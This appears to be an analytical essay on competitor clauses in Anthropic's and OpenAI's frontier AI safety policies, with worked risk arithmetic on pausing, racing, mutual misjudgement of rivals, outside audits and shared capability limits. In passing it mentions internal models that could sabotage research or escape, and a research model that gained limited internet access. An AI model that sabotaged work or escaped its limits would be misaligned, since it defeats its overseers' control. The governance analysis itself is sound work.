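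Competitor clauses may also have legal effects. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own practices, so a company that writes a competitor clause into the framework it publishes under that law could arguably lower its safeguards under the clause without breaching the framework. OpenAI explains how it meets SB 53 and the EU AI Act in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

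### Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy requires it to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards for each threat, even when it also compares itself with competitors. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misaligned models rests on eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. All eight concern Anthropic's own models, precautions and analysis, so competitors' models could not make any of them true.

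This form of argument is right for loss of control, where each additional risky model adds its own danger. The section focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it calls "Model 2". Keeping a model inside the company stops outsiders from misusing it, but the model could still sabotage research or escape. Under the policy, the report therefore covers internal models that could pose misalignment or research risks well above those of earlier models. A rival's model is not a substitute for Model 2 here, because nobody outside Anthropic was choosing between them.

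### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME when version 3 of the company's safety policy appeared that stopping training models would not really help anyone. OpenAI agrees that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

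Suppose a careful lab's models add 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add 8. If the careful lab's safety research cuts its rivals' risk by 15%, it removes 1.2 points, which is more than the lab's models add. A pause that ended the research would raise the total risk by 0.2 points, but if half of the research benefit survived, the pause would lower the total by 0.4 points. The argument against pausing therefore depends on how much safety research needs the newest models and how many rivals use the results. A benefits analysis of the kind that version 3.4 requires would be a good place to estimate both.

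The argument is also weaker for loss of control, because a lab that pauses a risky model removes nearly all the risk that model adds, whatever its rivals do.

Two recent pauses have tested the claim that it is impractical for one company to pause alone. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It said the pause hurt it competitively. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development.

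So both companies have been willing to stop something without waiting for everyone else. But eleven days is short compared with the roughly three months by which open-weight models trail the leading closed ones, and Anthropic's pause is too recent for anyone to measure any disadvantage it caused. The policy's argument is also mainly about pausing development, which differs from pausing releases because a company that stops releasing can keep using its newest models for its own safety research.

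### What a third developer adds

A commenter on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* offers a counterexample that supports carrying on, in which a third developer raises the chance of doom only from 86.4% to 89.28%.

These figures are consistent with a 90% chance that advanced AI is dangerous and, if it is, an independent 80% chance that each developer causes a disaster. The risk is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.2²) = 86.4% with two developers and 0.9 × (1 − 0.2³) = 89.28% with three.

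The arithmetic is right, but it does little to justify the third developer. An increase of 2.88 percentage points in the chance of doom is enormous by any ordinary standard, and it looks small only next to the 86.4% that the others have already created. Each of the three could also claim to add just 2.88 points, for a total of 8.64, which would leave about 80 points of the risk not counted as anyone's marginal contribution.

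A third developer might answer that it can make the other two safer by joining the race. In the same model, a newcomer as dangerous as its rivals must cut each rival's chance of causing a disaster from 80% to about 55% to cancel the risk it adds. If its own chance is only 20%, it needs to bring theirs down to about 78%. Joining the race to improve it is therefore far easier to defend if the developer has strong safeguards of its own. A competitor clause that lets a company weaken those safeguards undermines one of its best reasons for being in the race.

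### Judging rivals from outside

Any competitor clause requires a company to assess safeguards it cannot inspect. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario in its appendix applies. OpenAI's routine review relies on public evidence of rivals' safeguards, so it will miss precautions that a rival keeps secret, perhaps to avoid helping attackers.

Even modest errors can add up if both companies act on them. Suppose two labs each score 80 out of 100 on some measure of protection, and each underestimates the other's score by 10%. Lab A thinks Lab B is at 72 and relaxes its own protections to 73, intending to stay just ahead. B then estimates A's score at about 66 and relaxes to 67. After six such moves the score is about 47, and after ten it is about 34, although each lab believes throughout that it is the safer one. OpenAI's demand for rigorous confirmation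 should prevent such mistakes, but that confirmation is difficult when the rival has published little.

The most important detail in these clauses may be what a company must do when the evidence about its rivals is inconclusive. OpenAI must keep its stricter safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival is careless. Anthropic promises to match safe competitors, but it has no duty to delay unless it has strong evidence that all of them are safe, so it can proceed when it is unsure. OpenAI's approach is safer because a lab usually knows much less about its rivals' precautions than about its own.

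In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gives Anthropic's change qualified approval. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. It welcomes the Risk Reports and the published roadmap of safety goals, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures.

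GovAI is right that an empty promise can mislead people who rely on it. But a promise that a company might break still has some value, because breaking it in public is embarrassing and employees, journalists and regulators can object. Weakening the promise in advance removes that pressure. As GovAI says, whether the change was worthwhile depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies react.

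### How two labs can both follow the rule

OpenAI's wording prevents the simplest form of the two-lab trap. Neither lab can invoke the clause first, because each must confirm that the other already has a model without comparable safeguards. The two labs also can't each be more protective than the other on a single scale, but if one had better filters and the other had better security, each might sincerely consider itself safer. Anthropic's exception of 2024 and 2025 was more vulnerable to the trap. If each lab forecast that the other was about to pass a threshold without safeguards, both could lower their own and so make both forecasts come true.

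A third lab can create the trap even under OpenAI's wording. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1% if every lab has strong safeguards and 10% if at least one does not. Lab C launches a hosted model with weak safeguards. Lab A confirms this and relaxes its own safeguards to just above C's level, which leaves the risk at 10%. Lab B does the same. Both announce the change, and both are still safer than C. Then C's government shuts down C's service. The risk stays at 10% because A and B still have weak safeguards, and neither can lower it by restoring its own safeguards alone.

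A more careful forecast would have revealed the problem. If C had a 30% chance of being shut down, A's decision to relax raised expected yearly risk by 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 points, which is surely a meaningful increase. B's decision then added no risk, because A had already removed the benefit of shutting C down. OpenAI's clause doesn't require the company to restore its old safeguards once the rival has improved or withdrawn, and it would be stronger if it did.

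If competitor C had released open weights instead, nobody could withdraw its model, and the case for relaxing safeguards would be stronger. But a competitor clause should work like a temporary exemption when the rival's model is hosted, because the rival could still withdraw it.

### Matching safer rivals

One remedy is for the clause to require stronger safety measures when competitors behave well, as well as allowing weaker ones when they behave badly. Anthropic's promise to match competitors that have strong safety measures does this. But if labs A and B each promise to be safe once they have strong evidence that the other is, each may wait for the other, and both can release dangerous models without breaking their promises.

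A better promise would take effect only once every lab on a named list has committed to the same standard and lets outsiders check its compliance. No lab would then have to go first or give up its position to a rival that has promised nothing. The list must include the labs that matter but be short enough for all of them to sign, because a promise that waits for every developer in the world would probably never take effect.

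Anthropic's commitment to adopt a competitor's safeguards if they are significantly better avoids the problem, because one competitor with such safeguards is enough to trigger the commitment. It is also the weakest of the three clauses, since it requires effort but no delay. It would help most with safeguards that are easy to build once somebody has worked out how.

### Letting outsiders check

Outside verification would help every kind of competitor clause. OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

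Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers to read its Risk Reports with few or no redactions and publish their judgement. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. But the policy requires a full review only when the trust asks for one, or when a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. A separate review checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

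These arrangements examine one company at a time, but a competitor clause requires comparing companies. An assessor with access to several labs could tell one lab that another's safeguards were stronger than it thought, without revealing how they worked. This would have stopped the decline at the first step in the example of two labs that kept underestimating each other. Verification cannot help when a rival really is careless, because it would only confirm that the clause applies.

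### Common limits

In late 2026 both companies began to argue for limits that would bind them both. In September, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been in contact with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. That month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed "pacing the frontier" through collective action among labs, combined with government measures to shift labs' incentives and help them monitor and coordinate.

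OpenAI made its most ambitious proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that labs would need safeguards before each increase in capability. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. To help establish a common measure of progress, OpenAI also decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time.

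The proposal does not specify where the first limit would lie or what evidence would pass the check. These are separate problems, because perplexity might help show that a model had reached a threshold but not whether people can monitor the model. Until the labs also agree on who reviews the evidence and who can order a halt, each would judge its own compliance, much as it does under its current policy.

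Anthropic's proposals give a larger role to law. Version 3.4 already says that the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate. It also calls for countries to harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sets out principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps towards them. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

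A limit that several labs adopt together can reduce risk even when one lab pausing alone would not. Suppose three leading labs each plan to release a model, any one of which would raise the yearly risk from 1% to 10%, and more releases would add no further risk. If one lab holds back and the other two go ahead, the risk is still 10%. If all three hold back, and two labs outside the agreement each have an independent 20% chance of releasing an equally dangerous model, the expected reduction is 0.8² × 9, or about 5.8 percentage points. With five outside labs, the expected reduction falls to about 2.9 points.

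An agreement among the leading companies is worth having even if it is incomplete, but its value shrinks as more outsiders catch up, so the companies have most to gain by acting early. A private agreement would be easy to leave, and competition authorities might object to rivals agreeing to hold back their products. A law could bind unwilling companies, but only those within reach of the governments that passed it.

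Competitor clauses would still be needed under a common limit on how capable models may become, because each company would still choose its own safeguards for models below the limit. Many of those models can already help attackers, so any agreement on limits should also set minimum safeguards that a company must keep even if a developer outside the agreement does not.
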